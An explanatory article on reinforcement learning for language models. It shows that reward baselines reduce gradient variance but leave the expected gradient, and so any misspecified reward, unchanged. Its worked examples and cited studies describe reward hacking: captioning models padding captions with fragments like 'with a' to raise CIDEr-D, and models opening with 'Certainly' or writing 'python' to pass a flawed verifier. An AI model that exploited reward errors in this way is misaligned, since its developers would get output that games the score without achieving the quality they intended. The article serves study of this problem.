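# Why reward baselines and variance reduction cannot fix a misspecified reward

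## Training a language model on an imperfect score

Reinforcement learning methods train a model by scoring its outputs and making the higher-scoring ones more probable. Developers apply them to language models when they can judge a finished text but cannot write down the one right text for every input, as with image captions, summaries and chatbot answers. The score, called the reward, is a single number and almost always just an approximation of what the developers want. The learning signal it yields is also noisy. Developers usually reduce the noise by subtracting a reference value, called a baseline, from the reward before each update. This makes training steadier and often leads to higher scores, but it does not make the reward a closer match to what the developers want. The two problems are easy to confuse because reducing the noise can raise the score, which looks like progress on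 both.

### Policies, samples and the average score

Given an input x, such as a prompt or an image, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next word, draws one, adds it to the text and repeats until it draws an end marker. Multiplying the probabilities of the successive words gives the probability of the whole output y, written π(y|x). Researchers call this distribution over outputs the policy. *Self-critical Sequence Training for Image Captioning* (Rennie, Marcheret and colleagues, 2016) used policies of this kind to caption images. The networks wrote each caption word by word from a vocabulary of 10,096 words and received a reward only at the end, which was the finished caption's score on an automatic metric.

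The older way to train such a model is to have it predict the next word of captions that people wrote. Rennie and colleagues give two reasons for going further. During that training the model always continues a human's words, but in use it continues its own, so its mistakes accumulate. Captions are also later judged by a different metric from next-word prediction. Training directly on that metric is difficult because counting matching words gives no gradient to follow. A slight change to the model's parameters leaves the caption, and therefore its score, the same.

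Reinforcement learning gets around this by maximising the average score instead of the score of any one caption. The average does change smoothly, because the probabilities do. In symbols, the objective is

J_r = E[r(x,y)],

where r(x,y) is the reward and E is the average over inputs x and over outputs y drawn from the policy. For a single input this is just the sum of π(y|x) r(x,y) over all possible outputs. The objective has not dated. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, write down the same quantity as what PPO and GRPO, two widely used algorithms for training language models, set out to maximise (sometimes with an extra term that penalises drifting too far from a reference model).

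### REINFORCE, and why one sample is noisy

Nobody can compute that sum, because a vocabulary of 10,096 words allows about 10⁴⁰ possible ten-word captions. *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning* (Williams, 1992) shows how to increase the average without computing it. The derivation takes three steps, where ∇ is the gradient with respect to the model's parameters, the direction of steepest increase.

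1. The reward of a given output does not depend on the parameters, so for one input ∇J_r is the sum over outputs of r(x,y) ∇π(y|x).
2. By the rule for differentiating a logarithm, ∇π(y|x) = π(y|x) ∇log π(y|x).
3. Substituting, ∇J_r is the sum of π(y|x) r(x,y) ∇log π(y|x), which is the average of r(x,y) ∇log π(y|x) over outputs drawn from the policy.

An average over draws is something one can estimate by drawing. The model produces one output, the metric scores it, and the training program takes a small step along

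r(x,y) ∇log π(y|x).

The first factor sets how far to move, and the second is the direction that makes this output more probable. A negative reward reverses the direction.

Williams called this family of algorithms REINFORCE, an acronym for "REward Increment = Nonnegative Factor x Offset Reinforcement x Characteristic Eligibility". The "offset" is the baseline, which he set to zero in his simplest cases. He proved that when all parameters share one step size, the average update is proportional to the gradient of the expected reward. The gradient estimate is therefore unbiased, meaning that individual estimates vary but average out to the true gradient. The proof places no condition on where the reward comes from, so it holds for a bad score as well as a good one.

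The gradient variance can be large because each draw carries information about only one of the many outputs the policy could have produced. Caption metrics also never go below zero, so without a baseline, any draw with a positive score makes that caption more probable, even if it is poor. Good captions win out only because their updates are larger, and that takes many draws to show. Williams found REINFORCE "generally very slow even when it succeeds". Rennie and colleagues name high variance as the method's major limitation, although in practice they too approximate the gradient with a single sampled caption per image.

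### The score and what it stands in for

Training maximises a proxy reward, which stands in for the intended quality, u(x,y), or how good the designers would judge the output to be. u is never measured during training, mostly because of the cost of human judgements. Vedantam, Zitnick and Parikh (2014), in *CIDEr*, describe human studies as expensive, slow and hard to reproduce. The training set of Rennie and colleagues held 113,287 images, so even one sampled caption per image would require more than 113,000 human judgements on every pass through the data.

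When r and u are on the same scale, the reward error is e(x,y) = r(x,y) − u(x,y). An error can be harmless. A metric that scored every caption 0.3 too high would still rank the captions correctly. Here, a misspecified reward is one that gets the order wrong.

Most automatic metrics compare the output with texts that people wrote for the same input. They count n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words.

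BLEU, a metric from machine translation, measures the fraction of the output's n-grams, from single words to runs of four, that also occur in the human references. It caps the credit for repeated words and penalizes short outputs. The central idea in Papineni (2002) is that a translation is better the closer it is to a professional one. A correct paraphrase can score badly because it may share few n-grams with the references. *Microsoft COCO Captions* (Chen, Fang and colleagues, 2015) points out that BLEU also works poorly on individual sentences, because the longer runs rarely match.

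ROUGE, a metric from text summarisation, mainly measures how much of the reference texts' wording appears in the output, which tends to favour long outputs.

CIDEr was built for image captions. It gives more weight to n-grams that are rare across the dataset, so that "frisbee" counts for more than "on a", and then averages the output's similarity to each of the human captions. *Vision-Based Natural Language Scene Understanding for Autonomous Driving* (2026) still uses it, among other measures, to evaluate descriptions of traffic scenes. CIDEr measures how closely a caption resembles the way most people would describe the picture, but its inventors warn that "What humans like often does not correspond to what is human-like." On one set of captions that people had rated from 1 to 5, they report a rank correlation of 0.58 between CIDEr and the ratings. This is slightly higher than the 0.56 for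 METEOR, a rival metric, but still low enough that a caption can easily score well and read badly.

None of these three metrics uses the image or the source document, so a false caption made of the right words can score well on all of them.

A learned reward model is a second network that developers train on human preference data, typically people's choices between two answers, to score new answers. It needs no reference texts, so developers can use it for open-ended conversation. But it can learn to reward incidental features that correlated with people's choices. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, calls its signal "at best a proxy objective" and mentions length bias among the surprises of using it. Rewards that sound objective are imperfect too. Shang and colleagues note that automatic checkers for mathematics usually ignore the intermediate steps and sometimes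 misread the answer, and that unit tests for code are always incomplete.

Vedantam and colleagues expected developers to optimise against CIDEr, so they also published CIDEr-D, a version meant to block what Chen and colleagues call gaming, where a sentence that people judge to be poor gets a high score. CIDEr reduces words to their stems, so using the wrong form of a word doesn't lower a caption's score. CIDEr-D removes the stemming, penalises captions whose length differs from that of the references, and stops counting an n-gram once the caption has used it as often as the reference does.

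The hardened score, CIDEr-D, can still diverge widely from caption quality. Chen and colleagues scored an extra human caption for each test image against five others, and the human captions averaged 0.854. A captioning system that Rennie and colleagues trained on CIDEr-D later scored 1.147 on the same evaluation server (they print it as 114.7). That is about a third higher than the human score, but the system's captions were probably not a third better than people's.

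### Three captions

Suppose an image shows a brown dog catching a red frisbee in a park, and the policy can produce only three captions for it.

| Caption | Text | Probability | Proxy reward r | Intended quality u | Error r − u |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | a brown dog catches a red frisbee in a park | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| B | a dog outside | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| C | a brown dog catches a red frisbee in a park with a | 0.1 | 1.2 | 0.2 | 1.0 |

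Caption A is complete and accurate. Caption B is vague, and the metric lowers its score by the right amount. Caption C is A with two dangling words added. The metric counts these words as further matches with human captions, but the designers consider a caption that breaks off mid-phrase nearly worthless. The metric and numbers here are invented, but Rennie and colleagues found the same flaw in practice. Fragments such as "with a" and "and a" raised the CIDEr-D score, even though CIDEr-D was designed to resist gaming.

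The proxy scores two of the three captions correctly, and those two make up 90% of what the model produces. It is still misspecified, because it ranks C first and the designers rank C last. At the start, the average proxy reward is 0.5 × 1.0 + 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 1.2 = 0.82, and the average intended quality is 0.72. A policy that maximised the proxy would always produce C, giving an average proxy reward of 1.2 and an average intended quality of 0.2.

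In a simple version of the model, each caption has one adjustable number, called a logit. The softmax formula turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total. When a caption with reward r is drawn, REINFORCE without a baseline estimates the gradient for that caption's logit as r(1 − p), where p is the caption's probability. For every other caption's logit, the estimate is −rq, where q is that other caption's probability.

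| | Chance | Logit of A | Logit of B | Logit of C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate if the model draws A | 0.5 | +0.50 | −0.40 | −0.10 |
| Estimate if the model draws B | 0.4 | −0.25 | +0.30 | −0.05 |
| Estimate if the model draws C | 0.1 | −0.60 | −0.48 | +1.08 |
| Expected gradient of the proxy reward | | +0.090 | −0.128 | +0.038 |
| Expected gradient of the intended quality | | +0.140 | −0.088 | −0.052 |

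For caption B, both expected gradients lower the logit, so the proxy has the direction right. But in 40% of draws the model produces B and earns a positive reward, and the update makes B more likely. A single update may therefore point the wrong way. The remedy is to average over more draws or use an estimate with lower variance.

For caption B, training had a noisy estimate of the right direction, but for caption C the average update is in the wrong direction. Nine draws in ten lower C's logit, and the tenth raises it enough to make the average change +0.038. Single estimates of that average have a standard deviation of about 0.35, roughly nine times the average itself, so a developer could learn very little from a few draws. Averaging 10,000 draws reduces the standard deviation to about 0.0035. The developer can then be very confident that the update will make C more probable, when by the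 designers' own standard it should make C less probable.

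## Why a baseline leaves the expected gradient unchanged

Nobody draws 10,000 captions of one image to make a single update. A much cheaper way to reduce the noise is to subtract a baseline b from the reward, so that the training program steps along

(r(x,y) − b) ∇log π(y|x).

The difference r(x,y) − b is the advantage. Training makes an output more probable if it scores above the baseline and less probable if it scores below, so a poor caption no longer becomes more probable just because its score is positive. Averaged over everything the policy might produce, however, subtracting the baseline does not change what training rewards.

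### The proof

Multiplying out the bracket gives the old estimate minus b ∇log π(y|x). The baseline therefore changes the expected gradient only if that extra term has a non-zero average. For one input x, with sums running over all possible outputs y:

1. E[b ∇log π(y|x)] = Σ π(y|x) b ∇log π(y|x). The outputs come from the current policy, so each has weight π(y|x).
2. = b Σ π(y|x) ∇log π(y|x). The baseline is the same number whichever output the model draws, so it comes out of the sum.
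3. = b Σ ∇π(y|x). This is the rule for differentiating a logarithm, and it needs the weight in the sum and the probability inside the logarithm to be the same.
4. = b ∇Σ π(y|x). A sum of gradients is the gradient of the sum.
5. = b ∇1 = 0. Probabilities add up to 1 whatever the parameters are, so their sum has no gradient.

A model can make one output more probable only by making others less probable. If every output gets the same push b whenever it is sampled, the pushes cancel on average. The reward r does not appear in any of the five lines, so the result holds for any metric, including a bad one.

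Rennie and colleagues print nearly the same chain of equalities in their captioning paper. It uses two premises, and both need some care.

### What the baseline may depend on

Line 2 fails if b varies with the sampled output. The sum becomes Σ b(x,y) ∇π(y|x), which is the gradient of the average of b, so training increases the average of r − b instead of the average of r. In the extreme case, b is the reward of the sampled output, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing. *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* (2026) states that the baseline must be independent of the response given the prompt, and warns that violating this condition can make training converge to a worse policy.

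The baseline can still depend on the input, because its expected contribution to the gradient is zero for each input and therefore zero when averaged over all inputs. For example, a photograph that is easy to caption can have a higher baseline than a difficult one.

The baseline b can also depend on the model's parameters, even though the proof differentiates with respect to them, because the training program never differentiates b. It computes b as a number and multiplies ∇log π(y|x) by it. The five-line proof holds at any one setting of the parameters, so it still holds after an update changes the parameters and the value of b. Williams allowed each parameter its own baseline, which works because the argument applies to each component of the gradient separately.

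The baseline can also depend on part of the output if the training program treats each word as a separate choice. The log-probability of a caption is the sum of the log-probabilities of its words, and the same five lines apply to each word, with "the next word" in place of "the output". So the baseline for the seventh word may depend on the first six. Rennie and colleagues tried a version in which the model greedily completes the caption from the words sampled so far, and the completed caption's score is the baseline. The gradient estimate remained unbiased, but there was no significant additional gain.

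### Where the outputs must come from

Lines 1 and 3 hold only if the outputs come from the policy being trained. *The Definitive Guide to Policy Gradients in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Lehmann, 2024) calls methods that meet this condition on-policy.

Suppose the three captions have current probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, but the draws come from an older copy of the model with probabilities 0.4, 0.5 and 0.1. With one logit per caption, the average of ∇log π over those draws is the older probabilities minus the current ones, (−0.1, +0.1, 0), instead of zero. Subtracting a baseline of 0.82 from the reward then adds 0.082 to the average update for A and subtracts 0.082 from the one for B. For A, this error is nearly as large as the true expected gradient of 0.090.

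Large training systems rarely meet the condition exactly. Han and Hu (2026), in *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation*, describe systems that generate text with one program and compute gradients with another. The two programs can assign slightly different probabilities to the same text even when their parameters are identical, and the generating copy may also be a few updates behind. The usual correction multiplies each estimate by the ratio of the current policy's probability to the generating policy's probability. This restores the weights that line 3 needs, and the baseline term averages to zero again. (Developers often cap the ratio to keep it from getting huge, and then the baseline can shift the average update after all.)

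### Baselines in use

The simplest baseline is a constant. Slightly better is a moving average of past rewards, for which Williams gives the formula

b(t) = γ r(t−1) + (1−γ) b(t−1),

where t counts the updates and γ, between 0 and 1, sets how quickly old rewards fade. It costs one stored number. Williams attaches the condition that the average must never include the current output's reward, and the formula meets it by stopping at t−1. The weakness is that all inputs share one value. If captions of an easy image score around 1.2 and captions of a hard one around 0.4, an average of 0.8 gives nearly every caption of the easy image a positive advantage and nearly every caption of the hard image a negative one. The expected gradient is still correct, but much of the noise remains.

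A learned critic makes the baseline specific to the input. The baseline is b = v(x), where v is a second network that developers train alongside the policy to predict the policy's reward. But developers must then store and train this extra network. *A Better Variant of Self-Critical Sequence Training* (Luo, 2020) says that MIXER was the first system to train text generation with REINFORCE and that it used a learned baseline. PPO also has a critic.

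A critic satisfies the independence condition if it uses only the input, or the input and the words so far, and makes its prediction before it trains on the reward in question. The prediction doesn't have to be accurate. A critic that predicted 5 for every caption would make the updates very noisy, but it wouldn't change their average. This holds only when the critic provides a baseline to subtract from the measured reward, because a critic that replaces the reward can bias the gradient.

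Rennie and colleagues wanted to avoid training a critic, so they used the model's own greedy caption. Their self-critical baseline is

b = r(x,ŷ),

where ŷ is the caption the model produces by taking the most probable word at each step. It costs one extra forward pass per image, plus the scoring of one more caption. Samples that beat the greedy caption become more probable and the others become less so. This is convenient because greedy decoding is also how the authors meant the finished system to write captions.

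The greedy caption depends on the image and the parameters but not on the random draw, so its reward is a valid baseline. When the model happens to sample the greedy caption, the advantage is zero, but b would have had the same value whatever the model had drawn.

The leave-one-out baseline needs several samples. The model draws K captions for the same image, and the baseline for caption k is the average reward of the others:

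b_k = (1/(K−1)) Σ_{j≠k} r(x,y_j).

The model draws the captions independently, so the other K−1 rewards don't depend on which caption is drawn as number k. Each caption is both a training sample and part of the baseline for the others. Luo compared this leave-one-out baseline with the self-critical baseline, sampling five captions per image in both cases, and found leave-one-out slightly faster because it needs no greedy decoding.

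### Group means that include the sample itself

GRPO also draws a group of G outputs per prompt, but it subtracts the mean reward R̄ of the whole group, including the output that the program is updating on. This breaks the independence condition, since a high reward for output i raises its own baseline. The damage turns out to be trivial. Writing r_i for the reward of output i and b_i for its leave-one-out baseline, the group mean is

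R̄ = (1/G) r_i + ((G−1)/G) b_i,

and subtracting it from r_i gives

r_i − R̄ = ((G−1)/G)(r_i − b_i).

Subtracting the mean reward of a group of G samples gives each sample its leave-one-out advantage multiplied by (G−1)/G. The average update therefore points in the same direction as the true gradient and has (G−1)/G of its length, which is 87.5% for a group of eight. Han and Hu point out that the learning rate absorbs this factor, so a method that only subtracts the group mean is in practice the leave-one-out method. The original GRPO also divides by the group's standard deviation, which this argument does not cover.

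The same algebra justifies an older algorithm. Weaver and Tao (2013), in *The Optimal Reward Baseline for Gradient-Based Reinforcement Learning*, a paper from 2001, subtract from each reward a running average of all rewards so far, including the current one. This violates Williams's condition, but the current reward makes up only 1/s of the average at step s. If each output earns a single reward and the policy stays fixed while the program estimates its gradient, including the current reward only multiplies the estimate at that step by (s−1)/s, which soon approaches 1.

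### How the subtraction lowers the variance

Statisticians use the same trick when they estimate other averages by sampling. Greensmith, Bartlett and Baxter (2004), in *Variance Reduction Techniques for Gradient Estimates in Reinforcement Learning*, identify the baseline as a control variate, which is a quantity with a known average that one subtracts from a noisy estimate. For an estimate f and a control variate φ,

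Var(f − φ) = Var(f) − 2Cov(f,φ) + Var(φ).

Subtracting φ from f reduces variance when twice their covariance exceeds the variance of φ. For policy gradients, f is r ∇log π and φ is b ∇log π, which averages to zero by the proof above. If most rewards are near 0.8, f is mostly 0.8 ∇log π plus a small remainder. A baseline of 0.8 removes the 0.8 ∇log π term, which adds noise but does not change the average.

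In the three-caption example, A, B and C earn proxy rewards of 1.0, 0.5 and 1.2. Two natural baselines are the mean reward, 0.82, and the greedy caption's reward, which is 1.0 if greedy decoding produces A, the most probable caption. The table shows the change in each logit for every possible draw.

| Baseline | Draw | Chance | Advantage | Logit of A | Logit of B | Logit of C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
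| 0.82 | A | 0.5 | +0.18 | +0.090 | −0.072 | −0.018 |
| 0.82 | B | 0.4 | −0.32 | +0.160 | −0.192 | +0.032 |
| 0.82 | C | 0.1 | +0.38 | −0.190 | −0.152 | +0.342 |
| 0.82 | Average | | | +0.090 | −0.128 | +0.038 |
| 1.0 | A | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.0 | B | 0.4 | −0.50 | +0.250 | −0.300 | +0.050 |
| 1.0 | C | 0.1 | +0.20 | −0.100 | −0.080 | +0.180 |
| 1.0 | Average | | | +0.090 | −0.128 | +0.038 |

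For example, the average for C under the mean baseline is 0.5 × (−0.018) + 0.4 × 0.032 + 0.1 × 0.342 = 0.038. Both averages match the expected gradient without a baseline, and any other constant baseline would give the same result.

The individual updates are very different, though. Without a baseline, drawing the vague caption B wrongly raised B's logit by 0.30. A baseline of 0.82 corrects this for B, since drawing B now lowers its logit by 0.192 and every other draw lowers it too.

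One measure of the noise is the sum of the variances of the gradient estimates for the three logits. It equals the average of (r − b)² L minus the squared length of the expected gradient, where L is the squared length of ∇log π for the caption drawn. If the model draws A, ∇log π is (0.5, −0.4, −0.1), so L = 0.25 + 0.16 + 0.01 = 0.42. For B, L is 0.62, and for C it is 1.22. The squared length of the expected gradient is 0.090² + 0.128² + 0.038² = 0.0259 for every baseline.

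| | Chance × L | b = 0 | b = 0.82 | b = 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: chance × L × (1.0 − b)² | 0.210 | 0.2100 | 0.0068 | 0 |
| B: chance × L × (0.5 − b)² | 0.248 | 0.0620 | 0.0254 | 0.0620 |
| C: chance × L × (1.2 − b)² | 0.122 | 0.1757 | 0.0176 | 0.0049 |
| Sum | 0.580 | 0.4477 | 0.0498 | 0.0669 |
| Minus squared length of expected gradient | | 0.0259 | 0.0259 | 0.0259 |
| Total variance | | 0.422 | 0.024 | 0.041 |

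Subtracting the mean reward cuts the variance by a factor of about 18, and subtracting the greedy caption's reward by a factor of about 10. Averaging n draws divides the variance by n, so one draw with the mean as baseline has about the same variance as the average of 18 draws without a baseline.

A baseline also makes training more consistent in promoting caption C, the broken fragment that the metric overrates and the designers rank last. C's average update stays at +0.038, but the standard deviation falls from 0.35 without a baseline to 0.10 with the mean reward as baseline and 0.05 with the greedy caption's reward. With the greedy baseline, no draw lowers C's logit, because drawing A leaves it unchanged and drawing B or C raises it.

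In practice nobody knows the mean reward for an image, so a leave-one-out baseline estimates it from a few samples. Han and Hu give a formula for the variance this adds. With two captions per image, the leave-one-out estimate in the example has a total variance of 0.046, compared with 0.020 for the greedy baseline. With five captions, both are about 0.008.

Luo found a similar pattern in real captioning models. Using one separately sampled caption as the baseline did worse than using the greedy caption, which Luo attributes to the noise in a single reward. With five captions, leave-one-out had lower variance than the greedy baseline throughout. Luo measured this by running each saved model on the training set, computing how much each parameter's gradient varied from batch to batch, and averaging over the parameters. So whether leave-one-out beats the greedy caption depends on the number of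 samples and on how close the greedy caption's score is to the mean.

### The baseline with the lowest variance

Williams's analysis gave no grounds for preferring one baseline to another. The mean reward does not in general minimise variance, though many people have since assumed that it is the best baseline. *Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025) still calls the expected reward for a prompt the baseline that minimises variance.

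Weaver and Tao recount Dayan's 1990 result that, for a policy with only two possible outputs, the best baseline weights each output's reward by the probability of the other output. Suppose a model writes a good caption, which scores 1, with probability 0.9, and a bad one, which scores 0, with probability 0.1. The mean reward is 0.9, but Dayan's baseline is 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0 = 0.1.

If a single logit controls the probability of the good caption, ∇log π is 0.1 when the model samples the good caption and −0.9 when it samples the bad one.

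| Baseline | Update if good | Update if bad | Average | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.0009 |
| 0.9 (mean reward) | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.09 | 0.0576 |
| 0.1 (Dayan's) | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0 |

With Dayan's baseline, every draw gives exactly the right update. Using the mean reward as the baseline instead makes the variance 64 times what it would be with no baseline, because the rare bad caption then causes a huge step. Subtracting the mean can therefore increase the variance, although it usually reduces it a great deal when the rewards are positive and close together.

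Greensmith and colleagues derive the general rule, which for a single reward per output is

b*(x) = E[r(x,y) L(x,y)] / E[L(x,y)],

with L the squared length of ∇log π(y|x) as before. This is an average of the rewards in which outputs with a large gradient count for more. They also show that any other baseline b adds E[L](b − b*)² to the variance. The mean reward is therefore a good choice when reward and gradient size are nearly unrelated. In their simulations of a system with three states, the mean improved on no baseline and the optimal baseline improved on the mean.

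For the three captions, the optimal baseline is (0.5 × 0.42 × 1.0 + 0.4 × 0.62 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 1.22 × 1.2) / 0.58 = 0.828. It is slightly above the mean reward because C has both the highest reward and the largest gradient. Using it instead of the mean reduces the variance only from 0.0239 to 0.0238. By the formula for the added variance, a baseline above 2 × 0.828, or about 1.66, would make the gradient estimate noisier than using no baseline.

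Weaver and Tao do prove a theorem in favour of the mean, but it concerns tasks in which rewards keep arriving and each action can affect many later ones. A discount factor between 0 and 1 sets how much those later rewards count. As it approaches 1, the best constant baseline approaches the long-run average reward. In their experiment on a three-state system, the best baseline was about 0.6 times the average at a discount factor of 0.4 and very close to the average at 0.99. A caption gets one reward when it is finished, so the theorem does not show that the mean is optimal for captions.

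The gap may be larger for chatbots and reasoning models. Han and Hu argue that the squared norm of the gradient grows with response length and that longer responses tend to earn higher rewards, which would put the optimal baseline above the mean reward. They infer this and do not measure how much variance the gap adds.

Most developers use the mean anyway because it is easy to estimate. *The Optimal Token Baseline* (2026) derives the same weighted average for language models, but computing the weights requires the size of the gradient for each sampled output separately. *DORA* (2026), a paper on a large-scale training system, writes the optimal constant baseline as the mean reward plus a correction, which it describes as generally impractical to compute for long text outputs.

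### The same maximum

All of these baselines, good or bad, give an expected gradient in the direction of ∇J_r at every setting of the parameters. The stationary points, where the gradient and the average update are zero, are therefore the same with and without a baseline. The maximum of J_r is also the same, since b is not part of J_r.

In the three-caption example, the expected gradient for a caption's logit is its probability times its reward minus the mean reward, with the subtraction done first. This gradient is zero for all three captions only if every caption with nonzero probability earns the same reward. Because the three rewards differ, one caption must have all the probability, a state that softmax training approaches but never reaches. Of the three such states, always producing C has the highest expected reward. Subtracting a baseline of 0.82 from every reward lowers C's from 1.2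 to 0.38 and the other two to 0.18 and −0.32, so C still has the highest reward. Two runs with different baselines may take different paths from the same start because their individual updates differ, but both optimize the same expected reward.

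## Which reward errors a baseline can remove

Subtracting a baseline doesn't change the expected gradient of the proxy reward, including the part caused by errors in the reward. A baseline can remove only the errors that contribute nothing to that expected gradient.

### Splitting the gradient

Since the reward error is e = r − u, the proxy reward is r = u + e, and the expected gradient splits as follows.

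1. ∇J_r = E[r ∇log π] = E[u ∇log π] + E[e ∇log π].
2. The term E[u ∇log π] is ∇J_u, the gradient that training would follow if it could score intended quality directly.
3. For any one input, ∇log π averages to zero, as in the baseline proof. When one factor of a product averages to zero, the average of the product is the covariance of the factors. So for each input the error term is the covariance of e and ∇log π over the possible outputs.

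Putting these together,

∇J_r = ∇J_u + E_x[Cov(e, ∇log π)],

where E_x is the average over inputs. An error can affect the expected gradient only if it differs between outputs for the same input. It therefore makes sense to write

e(x,y) = ē(x) + ẽ(x,y),

where ē(x) is the average error over everything the policy might write for x, and ẽ(x,y) is the remaining error of one particular output.

Suppose a reward model gives every answer to a medical question two points too many. A baseline specific to the prompt removes the two extra points. The expected gradient was already right, so this only makes the updates less noisy. Now suppose the reward model gives two extra points only to answers that contain a bulleted list. The error then differs between answers to the same question, so subtracting the same number from all of them cannot remove it.

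In the three-caption example, only the broken caption C carries an error. It has a probability of 0.1, so the average error is 0.1.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error e | 0 | 0 | +1.0 |
| Average error ē | +0.1 | +0.1 | +0.1 |
| Remaining error ẽ | −0.1 | −0.1 | +0.9 |
| Expected gradient of the intended quality | +0.140 | −0.088 | −0.052 |
| Added by the error | −0.050 | −0.040 | +0.090 |
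| Expected gradient of the proxy reward | +0.090 | −0.128 | +0.038 |

With one logit per caption, the error adds a term to each caption's update, equal to the caption's probability times its remaining error. This term reverses the sign of C's update. It also changes the updates for A and B, although the metric scores both correctly, because the three probabilities must add up to a fixed total.

The mean reward of 0.82 is the mean intended quality, 0.72, plus the average error, 0.10. Subtracting it gives C an advantage of 0.38, which is −0.52 for being a poor caption and +0.90 for the remaining error. The error has to be fairly large to do this. If the metric overrated C by less than about 0.58, C would score below the average and its logit would fall, at least at the start. (Shang and colleagues show that some reward errors are harmless for roughly this reason, and that others even help.)

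The split also changes as the policy changes. Once C has a probability of 0.9, the average error is 0.9, so subtracting it leaves only 0.1 of C's error. A mean-reward baseline removes the whole error only when the model writes only C, and by then the model produces no other captions for training to reinforce.

### Scoring noise

So far each caption has had one fixed score, but in practice a judge may score the same text differently on different days. We can write the score as r(x,y) + ε, where ε is random and averages to zero for every output. Then ε ∇log π also averages to zero, so the noise adds nothing to the expected gradient, and its effect on the estimated gradient averages out over enough draws.

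A baseline does not reduce this kind of noise, because it cannot depend on the output it is applied to and so cannot track the random error in that output's score. If the noise has standard deviation σ, it adds σ² E[L] to the total variance whatever the baseline, where L is the squared length of ∇log π as before. In the caption example E[L] is 0.58, so noise with a standard deviation of 0.3 adds 0.052, more than twice the 0.024 that remains after subtracting the mean reward. Only more draws, or several scorings of the same caption, reduce it. However, a baseline can remove noise that all the outputs for a prompt share. If a judge scores a whole group in one sitting and is lenient that day, subtracting the group mean removes the leniency.

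Much of the research on noisy rewards concerns verifiers, which are programs that accept or reject an answer, for example by comparing it with an answer key or running unit tests on code. Training against them goes by the name of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, survey 58 studies of verifier errors. They write ρ⁺ for the rate at which a verifier accepts wrong answers and ρ⁻ for the rate at which it rejects correct ones. If these rates are the same for all wrong answers and all correct answers, the average reward of an answer is

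ρ⁺ + (1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻) r\*,

where r\* is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The group-mean baseline removes the constant ρ⁺. It leaves the factor 1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻, which shortens the expected gradient without turning it. A verifier that wrongly accepts 20% and wrongly rejects 20% gives a gradient 60% as long as a perfect one would. If the two rates add up to 100% the gradient is zero, and beyond that it points backwards.

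Training can tolerate many random reward errors. In one experiment in the survey, researchers flipped the rewards for 40% of the questions, and Qwen2.5-7B's score on a mathematics benchmark still rose from 4.82% to 72.02%, compared with 75.85% without flips. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed at 30% flips, where the formula predicts only slower learning. The formula describes the average update, but a real run takes a finite number of noisy steps. Gupta and Joshi conclude that random errors mostly slow learning, but can also lower final accuracy when the training budget is fixed.

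### Errors that depend on the output

The noise stops averaging out when its rate depends on what the model wrote. Suppose a model gives three kinds of answers to a question: correct ones, plain wrong ones, and wrong ones that open with a confident stock phrase. One verifier accepts every wrong answer with the same probability. Another rarely accepts plain wrong answers but usually accepts those that open with the stock phrase.

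| Answer | Probability | Uniform verifier accepts | Advantage | Phrase-sensitive verifier accepts | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.4 | 80% | +0.36 | 80% | +0.36 |
| Wrong, plain | 0.5 | 20% | −0.24 | 6% | −0.38 |
| Wrong, with stock phrase | 0.1 | 20% | −0.24 | 90% | +0.46 |

Both verifiers reject 20% of correct answers and, at this point in training, accept 20% of wrong ones. The mean reward, and therefore the mean-reward baseline, is 0.44 for both. Yet under the phrase-sensitive verifier, wrong answers with the stock phrase have the largest average advantage. Verdicts on these answers are still partly random, but they are wrong on average, so more draws only bring the estimate closer to the wrong value.

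Many verifier errors are systematic, not random. If unit tests miss a bug, they accept the buggy program every time. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) studies persistent errors like this in a test suite that developers already use, and contrasts them with the randomly flipped labels of earlier work. Sampling more outputs only measures these errors more precisely, as with caption C.

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) compared random and systematic errors under controlled conditions in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*. They trained two small language models to add and subtract decimal numbers, with problems such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. They used DAPO, a variant of GRPO that computes advantages in the same way. With a perfect verifier, the models' accuracy rose from about 20% to about 90%. The researchers then introduced different kinds of errors into the verifier.

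Moderate random flipping delayed learning but hardly changed the final accuracy. Accuracy suffered much more when the verifier accepted any answer that contained a chosen word. When the word was "Certainly", the models learned to open with it and went on doing mostly correct arithmetic. When it was "python", they learned to write Python-like code followed by an arbitrary number. Gupta and Joshi report that accuracy stalled at 64.3% with "Certainly" and fell to 0.6% with "python", against 85.6% with the undamaged verifier. According to Egashira and colleagues, the results differed because answers with "Certainly" were often correct anyway, whereas answers with "python" tended to use a bad method for the arithmetic.

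The overall error rate was a poor predictor of the damage. In one version, the verifier accepted wrong answers close to the right one, on either side. Egashira and colleagues then changed it to accept near misses on one side only. This verifier made strictly fewer errors at the start, but training against it produced a worse result. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) found something similar by varying how many prompts shared the same wrongly accepted answer. Two repairs that removed the same number of errors led to true accuracies up to 38 points apart.

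Systematic errors don't always do damage. When the verifier rejected correct answers in a common format, the models switched formats and eventually did about as well as with a perfect verifier. Gupta and Joshi also list a case in which leaky unit tests inflated the training reward while accuracy on held-out problems stayed about the same. In the decomposition, the expected gradient depends on how the error varies between outputs that the policy actually produces, so an error rate averaged over all outputs is not enough to predict whether the errors will do damage.

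### Two worlds with the same reward

A baseline is a very simple function of the rewards, but a more elaborate one can't be guaranteed to spot caption C either. This includes an alarm for scores that rise too quickly or a penalty on captions that score suspiciously well. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) proves this for verifiers that accept or reject. The same idea works for any reward, as the three captions show.

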